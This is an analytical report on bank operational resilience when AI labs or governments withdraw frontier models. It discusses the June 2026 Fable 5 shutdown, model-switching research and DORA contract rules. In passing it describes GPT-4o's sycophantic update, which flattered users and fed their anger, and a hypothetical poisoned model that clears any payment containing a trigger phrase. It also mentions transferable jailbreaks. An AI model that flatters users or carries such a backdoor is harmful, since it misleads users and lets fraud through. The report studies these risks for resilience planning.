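Anthropic and the government spent much of those 18 days negotiating over what Anthropic would do in future, so the new filter does not explain why the shutdown lasted that long. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, faster reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill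 it takes to use, and how easily people can find it.

Such a scale could shorten the next dispute, since much of the June argument was about whether a small flaw justified a large response. But for the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic proposes to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately, and its proposal does not cover when it would withdraw a model altogether.

### What customers lost

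The best-documented complaint comes from Legion, a US company that builds tools for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion claimed that it had lost its main software development tool "instantaneously" and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

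Legion's account deserves some scepticism, because a company seeking a court order has a strong incentive to describe its losses as irreparable. Legion had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and Opus 4.8 was available throughout. Still, Legion describes a real kind of dependence. It complained that competitors move so fast that it could not win back the time it lost. That worry matters much more to a software start-up than to a bank, which needs a model good enough to sort tonight's fraud alerts and for which it hardly matters whether a rival has a slightly better one.

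Other customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model, and for older settings that might still send requests to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A bank with strict testing rules would not allow automatic upgrades in fraud handling, but one of its vendors might. The bank would then learn about the upgrade at roughly the same time as the withdrawal.

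Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That is a fair measure of how many people had access to it, but banks take much longer than three days to approve a model for a vital service. If the order had named Opus 4.8, which customers had been using for longer, the shutdown would probably have caused far more trouble, though we can't tell from the June case how much more.

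The episode also affected Anthropic's business. By October, the company was warning investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, disrupt its operations and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI has more experience than Anthropic of taking something away from a very large number of users. It did so twice in 2025 with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

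On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger, which OpenAI came to regard as a safety problem, particularly for people in poor mental health. The company first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm while it prepared a full reversal, which was slower. It began the reversal on 28 April and finished in about a day. Some of its expert testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests and early users' ratings were good.

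OpenAI withdrew the faulty GPT-4o update on its own judgement, from a product that hundreds of millions of people were using. The withdrawal was easy because the update was three days old and the previous version was ready to take over, so users got back the model they had been using for months. Businesses that had built on a dated version of GPT-4o through the API never received the update.

Rolling back works if the danger is in the latest change. If OpenAI had discovered the same flaw in every version of GPT-4o, it would have had to move everyone to a different model. Rolling back also requires the provider to still be running an older version, so each time it retires one, it has fewer to move customers to.

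In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. This was a product decision, unrelated to safety. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to the older model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. API customers never lost access. The chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

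OpenAI reversed the August removal in response to customers' complaints, much as Microsoft restored its services to Nayara in response to a lawsuit and bad publicity. Both companies could safely reverse their decisions.

### The Pentagon's six months

In February 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department gave Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

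The customer ended this relationship, so it was not a withdrawal by the provider. It is still rare evidence of how long a large organisation takes to leave a frontier lab. Claude was still in military use during the conflict with Iran that spring, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. On 15 June, about three and a half months after the label, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single AI provider (Fortune, 2026).

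The department took three and a half months to move two-thirds of its workflows, which is slow beside a bank's 24-hour tolerance, even though it had money, authority and a strong political motive. But the comparison is rough. The department had six months and may have seen no need to hurry. It did not explain what it counted as a workflow, and it probably moved the easy ones first. A bank replacing one model in one service would have a much smaller job. The figure is more useful as a warning about a bank that uses a lab's models in hundreds of places and has to leave the lab altogether.

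Courts then narrowed the effect of the dispute. In April an appeals court declined to suspend the label, while a judge in California blocked a wider government ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). As a result, defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other customers, MeriTalk explained. In September the Pentagon still considered the label in force despite a judge's ruling against it, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). A bank that also does defence work could likewise have a model allowed in one department and barred in another.

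The government gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's models, but gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw two of them from everyone else. The deadlines differed partly because the government was concerned about different dangers in each case. But it had also come to rely on Claude and could not have stopped using it in an afternoon.

### Limits at launch

Labs can avoid many of these problems by restricting a model before anyone depends on it. On 26 June 2026, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI agreed to this limit at the government's request but said it did not want the arrangement to become permanent. It released the model more widely in July. In September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public and gave it a limited release, according to AFP's *Google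 restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A limited launch gives outsiders time to find flaws while withdrawing the model would still cause little disruption. If Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak during a month of limited access, Anthropic could have changed the filter before Fable 5 reached the public. But the first approved users tend to be organisations that run critical infrastructure, and Glasswing's first members included financial firms. Banks with early access would therefore be the first to lose a model if something went wrong.

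| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | None | The previous version of GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5, or GPT-4o through the API; GPT-4o returned within days |
| Pentagon drops Anthropic, February 2026 | US government, as customer | Six months | Claude during the handover, then other providers |
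| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | A few hours | Anthropic's other models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Not needed, as the model was new | OpenAI's older models |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google | Not needed, as the model was new | Google's older models |

No lab in these cases decided for itself that a model version was unsafe and switched it off after customers had built on it for months. Such a withdrawal matters most for designation because customers who really depended on the model would get notice as short as June's. The lab also couldn't give angry customers Anthropic's simplest answer, which was that it had to obey an order.

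### Notice periods, contracts and uptime

Published notice periods, such as Anthropic's 60 days, cover ordinary retirements and would not have helped in June. Contracts usually also let a provider suspend a customer that misuses the service. Anthropic's terms for schools let it end a customer's access "at any time at its sole discretion" if it believes there is misuse. A bank can probably negotiate something less one-sided, but such a clause covers the customer's conduct, and in a safety withdrawal the customer has done nothing wrong. A bank should look for clauses that let the provider suspend a model because the law requires it or because the model itself has turned out to be dangerous.

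Without such a clause, the lab and the customer may disagree about what the customer has bought. Legion argued that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion was suing the government, so the case did not directly test what Anthropic owed it. If a lab withdrew a model on its own initiative, a customer with a similar contract could make the same argument against the lab.

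Uptime promises are even less useful in a withdrawal. A cloud company typically promises that a service will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and refunds part of the bill if it misses the target. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 30 days in June. A contract that measures uptime for the API as a whole would not have counted this as downtime, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. Contracts also commonly exclude interruptions required by law.

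Ordinary outages look very different from withdrawals or restrictions. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI's services, including its API, failed for more than four hours after new monitoring software overloaded its systems. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse without stopping the service. In the worst hour, they affected 16% of requests to one model.

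The fraud bank could have got through OpenAI's outage without a fallback if its staff had caught up with the backlog within 24 hours, but it could not have gone 18 days without one. An outage like OpenAI's can take down every model a provider offers, so only a second provider or the bank's own staff can fill the gap, whereas in June an older model from the same provider would have been enough. A bank that has prepared well for outages may therefore have a contract with a second lab that it can use for a few hours, but no model that could run its fraud handling for three weeks.

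## How hard it is to replace one model with another

A programmer can point a bank's software at a different frontier model in a few minutes, often by changing one name in the request. Getting equally good results from the new model takes much longer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, replacement models often did about as well as the old models on average but failed on some cases that the old models had handled reliably. A bank with a 24-hour impact tolerance therefore needs a fallback model that it has already tested. The evidence comes from software companies, open-source projects and public test questions, so applying it to banks involves some guesswork.

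### What a bank fits to one version

The hypothetical bank built much of its fraud system around one model. Staff revised the instructions by trial and error until that version gave the answers they wanted. If the model gives each alert a risk score out of 100, staff also chose a threshold, say 80, above which the bank holds the payment. Another model might score the same alerts higher, and the bank could then hold twice as many payments if it kept the same threshold. The bank's software requires answers in an exact format, and the model may need tools, such as a search of the customer's past payments. Risk staff also tested one particular version before managers approved it, and that approval doesn't cover a substitute.

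*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint's internal vetting had already ruled out many models over bias, licensing, hosting costs or where the data would be stored, which left 11 candidates. Two failed because they couldn't reliably produce the required format, three because the team couldn't confirm that they improved on the old model, and one because it was too slow.

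All five remaining models answered more accurately than Claude 3 Haiku, but only one was available in every region Verint needed, and it could not process files, so Verint had to replace one model with two. The old instructions caused surprisingly little trouble. The team rewrote them by hand and with automatic tools, and no version was clearly better than the original.

Most of the obstacles at Verint, such as vetting, data location and output format, were ones a bank could sort out before an emergency. The good accuracy results are less reassuring, because Claude 3 Haiku was an old, small model that almost any newer one had a fair chance of beating. A bank that lost the strongest model on the market would have to move to a weaker one.

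### Better on average, worse on some cases

Tursio, a company whose software turns employees' questions into database searches, had to move its instructions between versions of GPT. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old instructions passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4-32k, because Tursio had developed the instructions on it. After Tursio rewrote the instructions, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

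A 2% failure rate may be tolerable for a search tool, but at a bank that sorts 5,000 fraud alerts a day it would mean 100 wrong decisions daily. Tursio also had a year's notice of its first forced model change and three months' notice of its second, and a bank would not get that much notice if a model were withdrawn for safety reasons.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar result for a wider range of models. Instructions were tuned for each of 11 models and then tried on the others, which lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average on a reasoning test of 400 questions. The average loss is small, but it can hide large gains and losses.

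*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured these hidden changes. Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions on science, mathematics and following instructions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

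Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, average scores rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three tests, but results became reliably worse on 5% to 8.3% of the questions in each test. With the move to Sol, the average score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points, and results became worse on 13.3% of those questions.

These shares probably overstate the problem for routine bank work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes failed. But the bank can't assume its own difficult cases will be among those that improve. Asking each question once is also a weak test. Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment on smaller models in which single attempts missed 42% of the questions whose results had really changed.

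Almost all of the drop in Sol's score for following instructions came from small formatting differences. When Xu and Wu ignored these, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A person would hardly notice the differences, but a bank's software might reject the answer. A short program that corrects the formatting could fix much of this, provided the bank has written it before switching models.

Researchers argued over the same issue in 2023, after Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Xu and Wu credit the paper as early large-scale evidence that model versions behave differently. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered had fallen from 52% to 10%. Critics, including the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed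 out that the June version had merely added formatting marks around its code.

The critics also objected to a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, in which its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that had switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The critics were right that the study measured changes in behaviour rather than ability, but a change in behaviour alone can stop a bank's software from working if it depends on the old behaviour.

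Newer models can also do worse at multi-step office work. Toloka, a company that sells AI data and testing, ran GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models on 711 simulated business tasks, five times each. A run counted as a success only if the database ended up exactly right. According to Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the newer models scored 3.7 to 8.7 points lower, although they had beaten GPT-5.5 on most public tests. Typically, they found the right information and took the right action, but then took unnecessary ones, such as opening a duplicate case. In fraud handling, this kind of error might place two holds on one payment.

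Toloka tested the models in different months and can't rule out an unseen change in OpenAI's service. The result also seems unusual, since all 11 other upgrades within a model family that Toloka examined brought improvements. A bank should therefore expect a newer model from the same provider to be better overall, but still check it on the bank's own work.

There is no reliable shortcut for checking a replacement model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign identifies the cases that will get worse after an update. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures and run it whenever the provider or model version changes. A bank could also run this set on its fallback model every month.

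### What developers do when a model disappears

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched the public code site GitHub for changes that moved software away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirement notices. For models already shut down, an estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after it.

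This doesn't mean that four in five applications had broken. Among the late moves that Kim's reviewers confirmed as genuine, 40% were repairs to working systems and 45% were planned changes whose descriptions mentioned no fault. Many of these projects may have had few users or none. A bank has monitoring and paid staff, so it would be unlikely to leave its fraud system broken for 39 days, though a small software company that supplies the bank might take longer to fix a fault.

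Longer notice helped many more developers move on time. About 14% moved late when OpenAI gave a year's notice of ending one of its services, against 79% to 97% for several Anthropic models with about two months' notice. The gap is partly because leaving the OpenAI service required more rewriting and so more planning, but it is still a reason to expect trouble if a model is withdrawn without notice.

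Experience and preparation did not seem to help much. Projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to move late the next time. Developers who routed their requests through software designed to make models interchangeable had less code to change, but 70% of them still moved late. Only 8% of the moves that named a new model went to a different provider, so very few developers had practised the switch that a provider-wide shutdown would require.

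In 8% of the genuine moves, the failure was silent. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its software turned the error message into a default answer. A fraud-detection system with the same flaw might clear every alert or hold every payment without showing its operators an error.

### Switching between providers automatically

Many companies use a gateway, software that sits between them and several providers and sends requests to a second model when the first fails. This works well for keeping a conversation going if the company sets it up properly. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 mid-conversation failures. The second model could recall a fact from earlier in the conversation 99.2% of the time when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

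Pandey and Singh work for a company that sells this kind of routing, and they compared their gateway with a very weak alternative. They tested only whether the model could recall a fact, which is much easier than matching the original model at judging fraud alerts.

Their more worrying result was that, with 100 conversations running at once, software that retried failed requests at fixed intervals sent the second provider so many requests that the provider locked it out. Adding random and steadily growing delays between attempts solved the problem. One company can do this for its own software, but after a withdrawal many banks could turn to the same fallback provider at once. Kim saw a comparable rush in the week after several Anthropic model retirements, when developers published 25 times as many fixes as in a normal week.

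Gateways can also choose a model for each request, but not especially well. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on more than 400,000 examples and 33 models, and found that several recent ones, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. For an emergency, the bank would do better to choose and test one fallback for each task beforehand than to let a router choose.

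### Agents are harder to move

An agent depends on its harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. The tools often cause problems when the model is replaced. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a system for research groups, reports that a second model from the same family worked without changes to the harness, but a model from another family did not. It also cites tests in which a frontier model made several specialised agents worse, because their designers had built them around another model.

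Some of these failures are hard to see. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) lists six problems that came up when researchers moved one data-extraction task between providers through a single gateway. In one, the agent returned a correctly formatted answer without using its tools, so it had never read the data. A fraud agent that failed this way might report that a customer's past payments looked normal without having checked them.

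Other experiments are more encouraging. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness developed with GPT-5.3-Codex improved all six of the other models it was tried on, without changes. *Harness^2* (2026) reports gains of 0.3 to 17.3 points when three models used a harness that researchers had refined for a fourth. *FlowScout* (2026) breaks a job into explicit steps with a fixed role for the model in each. Its workflows kept about 91% of their original scores on average after researchers replaced the tools or the model.

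A harness that helps every model doesn't make the models equal. With the *MemoHarness* design, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.81 on a test of command-line work, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.58. A bank that kept this harness but switched from GPT-5.3-Codex to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have lost more than a quarter of its performance on that test.

A model that takes over an agent's job partway through also inherits the previous model's notes and past actions. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) swapped models partway through shopping, travel-planning and web-search tasks. The new model tended to copy the old one's way of working. Weaker models generally did better after taking over from stronger ones than they did alone, and stronger models did worse after taking over from weaker ones.

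This helps a bank that falls back to a weaker model, because the fallback benefits from the work already done. In one pairing, the weaker model scored 28.6 when it received the full record and 14.7 when it received a summary. But if a lab withdrew a model because of how it behaved, passing on the full record could also pass on the behaviour. This danger is speculative, because Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small open models and ordinary habits, such as how carefully a model checks a budget. Summaries reduced the copying, so the bank can choose between a more capable fallback and a lower risk of passing on the behaviour.

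For agents with long-term memory, *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing the new model on the old memory, completely rebuilding the index the agent uses to search that memory, and keeping a protected copy of the original records. None of these steps is difficult, but together they would be a lot of work to do for the first time at short notice.

### Does the fallback share the same faults?

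The more alike two models are, the easier it is to replace one with the other, but the more likely they are to fail in the same way. A fallback model is less useful if it has the weakness that led to the original's withdrawal.

Economists and computer scientists discuss part of this problem as "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), who showed that a shared scoring tool can seem best to each firm but leave society worse off, because all the firms then make the same mistakes. If a withdrawal drove most banks to the same fallback model, a fraudster who found a weakness at one bank could exploit it at the others.

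Models from different companies seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a test with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were especially similar among the larger and more accurate models, which a bank would most want as a fallback, even when they came from different providers.

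*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors always moved together. These figures are weaker evidence of similarity between the models than they seem, because each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two people who wrote down random probabilities for questions with evenly split outcomes would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. Some of the models may also have seen the answers in training.

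Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For a bank, the relevant questions are its own fraud alerts, so it can run its main model and its fallback on the same past alerts and count how often both get the same one wrong.

Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about the same person, as work cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows. After a switch, the bank might catch as much fraud as before but hold the payments of different customers, some of whom would complain.

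A replacement model can also have the same security weaknesses. Andy Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that attacks developed against openly available models often got past the safeguards of commercial ones. In June 2026, as Anthropic pointed out, other models could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. If a lab withdraws a model over a weakness of this kind, its customers may switch to another provider's model that has the same weakness, and the withdrawal will then disrupt them without making anyone much safer. If the danger comes from abilities that only the withdrawn model has, moving customers to a less capable one removes it.

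### What the exercises have tested

The UK authorities regularly rehearse large disruptions with the financial sector, but they have not announced an exercise built around losing a frontier model. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) covered an infrastructure failure that would force the whole sector to shut down and restart. The Bank's 2024 cyber stress test looked at wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial institutions. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that wholesale payment services can be so complex and bespoke that customers may be unable to replace them or move them elsewhere. The test's organisers wanted customers to explore how they would manage if their provider were unavailable for a long time. The same advice would suit a bank with a heavily customised AI system.

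The 2026 stress test comes closer to simulating a model's withdrawal. It covers disruption at a cloud provider and other third parties, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, and the Bank expects to publish findings in summer 2027. An industry simulation in October 2026 also used a cloud disruption. But a bank could expect the same model to return after a cloud failure, which it could not expect after a safety withdrawal.

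The Bank will add a frontier AI scenario in 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) describes it mainly in terms of threats from advanced AI, sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, and doesn't mention a provider switching off a model. The scenario also covers "AI-related operational disruption", which could include a withdrawal, but the Bank hasn't announced that it will. A separate exercise planned for December 2026 will test how the authorities coordinate when several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once.

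An exercise about hackers won't show how many banks would lose the same model on the same day. The Bank of England warned in November that common technologies and providers are deepening the links across the financial system. The focus on attacks is understandable, though, because 88% of firms in the Bank and FCA's research expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

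Labs could take part in these tests now. Systemic firms join the Bank's stress test voluntarily and in rotation, and the Bank also invites institutions it doesn't regulate as observers and advisers. A lab could use that role to explain how it would decide to withdraw a model and how much warning it could give.

Claims Journal reported in October 2026 that the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector. In the United States, the securities industry's trade body, SIFMA, ran an exercise called Quantum Dawn VIII. Its follow-up work includes mapping firms' dependence on cloud companies, other suppliers and the companies that supply them, according to Mondo Visione. Such a map could show which products would stop working if a lab withdrew a model.

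### How long a switch takes

No experiment has timed a bank's move to a new model. Kim measured how much code developers changed, which is a rough guide to the programming work. The times in the table are estimates that assume the bank already has a contract with the new model's provider. Negotiating one could add weeks or months.

| System | Code added (measured, median) | Time with a tested fallback (estimated) | Time without one (estimated) |
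|---|---|---|---|
| Simple task, such as summarising a complaint | 6 lines in 2 files | Under an hour | 1 to 3 days |
| Tuned workflow, such as sorting fraud alerts | 155 lines in 7 files if the system looks up documents; 693 lines in 14 files if the developer had further trained the model | A few hours | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Autonomous agent that uses tools | 63 lines in 5 files | About a day, mostly to check unfinished jobs | 1 to 3 months |

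Moving the agents took fewer lines of code than moving the tuned systems, but the estimate for agents is longer because they need more testing. An agent can go wrong at any step, and staff may have to undo the actions it took by mistake. A bank could shorten all these times by accepting worse results for a while, or by letting the new model suggest decisions while people make them.

Testing is also the main reason that replacing the fraud system's model could take weeks rather than hours. Suppose the old model sorts 95% of alerts correctly, and the bank wants to be reasonably sure of noticing if the new one manages only 93%. A standard statistical calculation shows that it would need about 2,200 alerts with known correct answers for each model. If the bank already has these, it can run the new model on them in an hour or two. If investigators have to label them at ten minutes an alert, the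 work will take about 370 hours, or roughly a working week for ten people, who would also be busy sorting new alerts by hand.

For a whole organisation, the closest real measurement is still the Pentagon's months-long move off Anthropic's models.

A tested fallback also goes out of date. Casey and colleagues report that Verint has to replace models roughly every 12 months, and a provider can change the service behind a model without changing its name. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* describes a change that was meant to make one hosted model more reliable but stopped it from using its tools properly, while every request still returned a success code. A bank that tested its fallback in January and lost its main model in June could find that the fallback no longer worked.

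## Where continuity duties and withdrawal collide

If the UK Treasury designated a lab today, the lab could still switch off a dangerous model without breaking any of the regulators' rules, unless a regulator ordered it to keep the model running. In the EU, switching off the model might break the lab's contracts with banks, because DORA requires those contracts to include a transition period and has no exception for unsafe services. The conflict is serious mainly when the model is dangerous, because each day of service then adds risk.

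The EU may face this conflict first. Officials who discussed DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 expect to oversee specialist AI developers directly, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

Much depends on why the lab is withdrawing the model. For example, suppose the Treasury has designated the lab that supplies the hypothetical bank, and the regulators treat the lab's API as a systemic service. Suppose also that the bank's EU subsidiary sorts its fraud alerts with the same model, so DORA applies to the subsidiary's contract.

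### The lab retires an old version

The lab announces that it will retire the bank's model version in 60 days and offers a newer one. In the UK this is a change to a systemic service, so the change management rule applies. The rule on ending a service probably doesn't, because the API stays available with other models.

The subsidiary may have more time than the bank. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) requires the subsidiary's contract to set notice periods for termination and to make the lab give notice of anything that might seriously affect its ability to provide the service. If the subsidiary had negotiated six months' notice for any loss of its version, the lab would have to keep that version running for it well after the 60 days.

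Without a tested fallback, the bank would need an estimated two to six weeks to replace this kind of model, so 60 days should be enough for its exit plan. Continuity duties can delay a model's retirement, but the delay only ties up some of the lab's computing capacity and puts nobody at risk.

### A new filter blocks the bank's fraud alerts

Suppose the lab finds a gap in its safeguards and tightens a filter, which blocks half of the bank's fraud alerts because they quote phishing messages. If this seriously disrupts fraud handling, the lab has to report it as an incident. The Bank of England (2024) and the other two regulators suggest reversing a change that goes wrong. This is safe for most software updates, but reversing a safety filter reopens the gap.

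The subsidiary can rely on the performance targets in its contract. Article 30 requires precise targets for services that support critical functions, so that the bank can demand corrective action when the lab misses them. The new filter would put the lab in breach if the lab had promised a usable answer to 99% of alerts, but not if it had promised only that the API would respond, because a refusal is a response.

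The European Union's *Article 28 General principles* (2022) also requires a right to terminate the contract if the service's performance changes. That right does little to help on the night the filter takes effect, when the bank needs staff or a fallback model to handle the blocked alerts.

Labs adjust filters far more often than they withdraw models, so a designated lab would most often run into the continuity rules when adjusting a filter. The rules could delay the filter while the lab tests it on banks' alerts, but they don't forbid it. The lab could apply the filter to everyone else immediately and to banks after the test, since a bank's fraud team is unlikely to use the model for an attack.

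### Criminals misuse the model

Suppose criminals are using a model to break into companies' computers. The lab would first try to close their accounts, which requires identifying them. In June 2026 Anthropic said it kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though this hurt its relations with customers. The lab would need to withdraw the model from everyone only if it could neither identify the criminals nor block their technique.

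The lab knows who the bank is and has no reason to suspect it. Serving the bank for another 30 days adds little danger as long as outsiders can't reach the model through the bank. DORA's transition period may oblige the lab to keep serving the subsidiary while it cuts off the public, and in the UK the lab could do the same voluntarily. The US government made a similar distinction in June, when it let known organisations back on to Mythos 5 first.

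The lab would have to check how the bank uses the model. A fraud system behind the bank's own security is fairly safe, although criminals write some of the text it reads, such as payment references. A customer-service chatbot is riskier, because anyone with an account could try the same technique on it. The lab also may not know which software vendors serve banks.

The continuity duties delay withdrawal here too, but only for customers the lab can identify. The bank would follow the same exit plan as for a retirement, with less time to carry it out.

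### The model itself is dangerous

The lab discovers that the model clears any payment whose reference contains a certain phrase, perhaps because someone tampered with its training data. Nobody knows how many criminals have learned the phrase. Each day of a transition period now adds risk, partly because the bank is still using the model.

In the UK, the lab has to report the shutdown like any other incident. The time without the model counts towards the lab's maximum tolerable disruption, even if the shutdown was deliberate, because the Bank of England and the other regulators want suppliers to assume for this limit that disruption will happen and not dwell on its cause. But when the regulators decide whether to take enforcement action, they consider how promptly and effectively the supplier put things right, so quickly withdrawing a dangerous model could count in the lab's favour.

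Only a direction from a regulator could forbid or delay the withdrawal. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator must consult the other two before giving one, and can limit it to a set period. It is hard to imagine any of them ordering a lab to keep a model in service that lets fraudulent payments through.

An order to keep a model available is easier to imagine when the danger lies outside finance. Suppose the model sorts fraud alerts well but, as a coding agent, sometimes plants vulnerabilities in other companies' software. If three large banks depend on it, a regulator whose objectives concern finance might reasonably want them to have another week of access.

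DORA is more of an obstacle. If withdrawing one version counts as ending the subsidiary's contract, the transition period applies. The lab could still point out that the period exists to reduce the risk of disruption at the bank, and that continuing to run a model that clears fraudulent payments would increase that risk. This argument fails if the model is dangerous only to people outside the bank.

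The lab's best argument may rest on the wording of Article 30, under which it must keep providing "the respective functions, or ICT services". If it offered the subsidiary an older model to sort the alerts, it would still be providing the function without the dangerous version. This would work only if the older model were good enough and didn't have the same flaw.

The bank would have 24 hours to switch to a tested fallback or bring in more staff. Its exit plan can't postpone the withdrawal and only determines how much damage the withdrawal does. Read literally, though, the DORA clause delays an urgent safety withdrawal, and a cautious lawyer would warn the lab that a sudden shutdown might breach the contract.

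### A government orders the shutdown

The fifth case is a repeat of the US order of June 2026. The UK rules already allow for a service that ends for legal reasons, so they wouldn't prevent a lab from complying. The DORA clause has no exception for government orders, but a lab facing criminal penalties would switch the model off and deal with any dispute with the bank later.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their validation procedures, data restrictions and promises to customers before sending work to another model. These checks could easily take the bank longer than 24 hours if it had not done them in advance. The firm also recommended that companies record when access stopped and which substitute they used.

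The order might also cover the fallback model. The June letter named two models from one company, but a US bank regulator or security agency worried about a whole class of models could name several labs in one order. A UK bank whose main and fallback models both came from US labs could then lose both at once. A model with downloadable weights, running on the bank's own servers, would keep working.

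### Laws that can require or reward a withdrawal

The clearest power to withdraw a model for safety reasons is in the EU's AI Act. Under Article 93, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*). For AI systems, the Act uses "withdraw" for stopping further supply and "recall" for disabling a system that customers already have. By analogy, switching off the bank's model would be a recall.

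The Commission can fine a provider that refuses its request to withdraw a model. Its AI Office can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls restriction, withdrawal or recall the most extreme measures available. Oddly, Article 93 sets a higher bar for requesting mitigation, a milder measure. The Commission may request mitigation only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU, but it may request withdrawal whenever this is necessary and appropriate.

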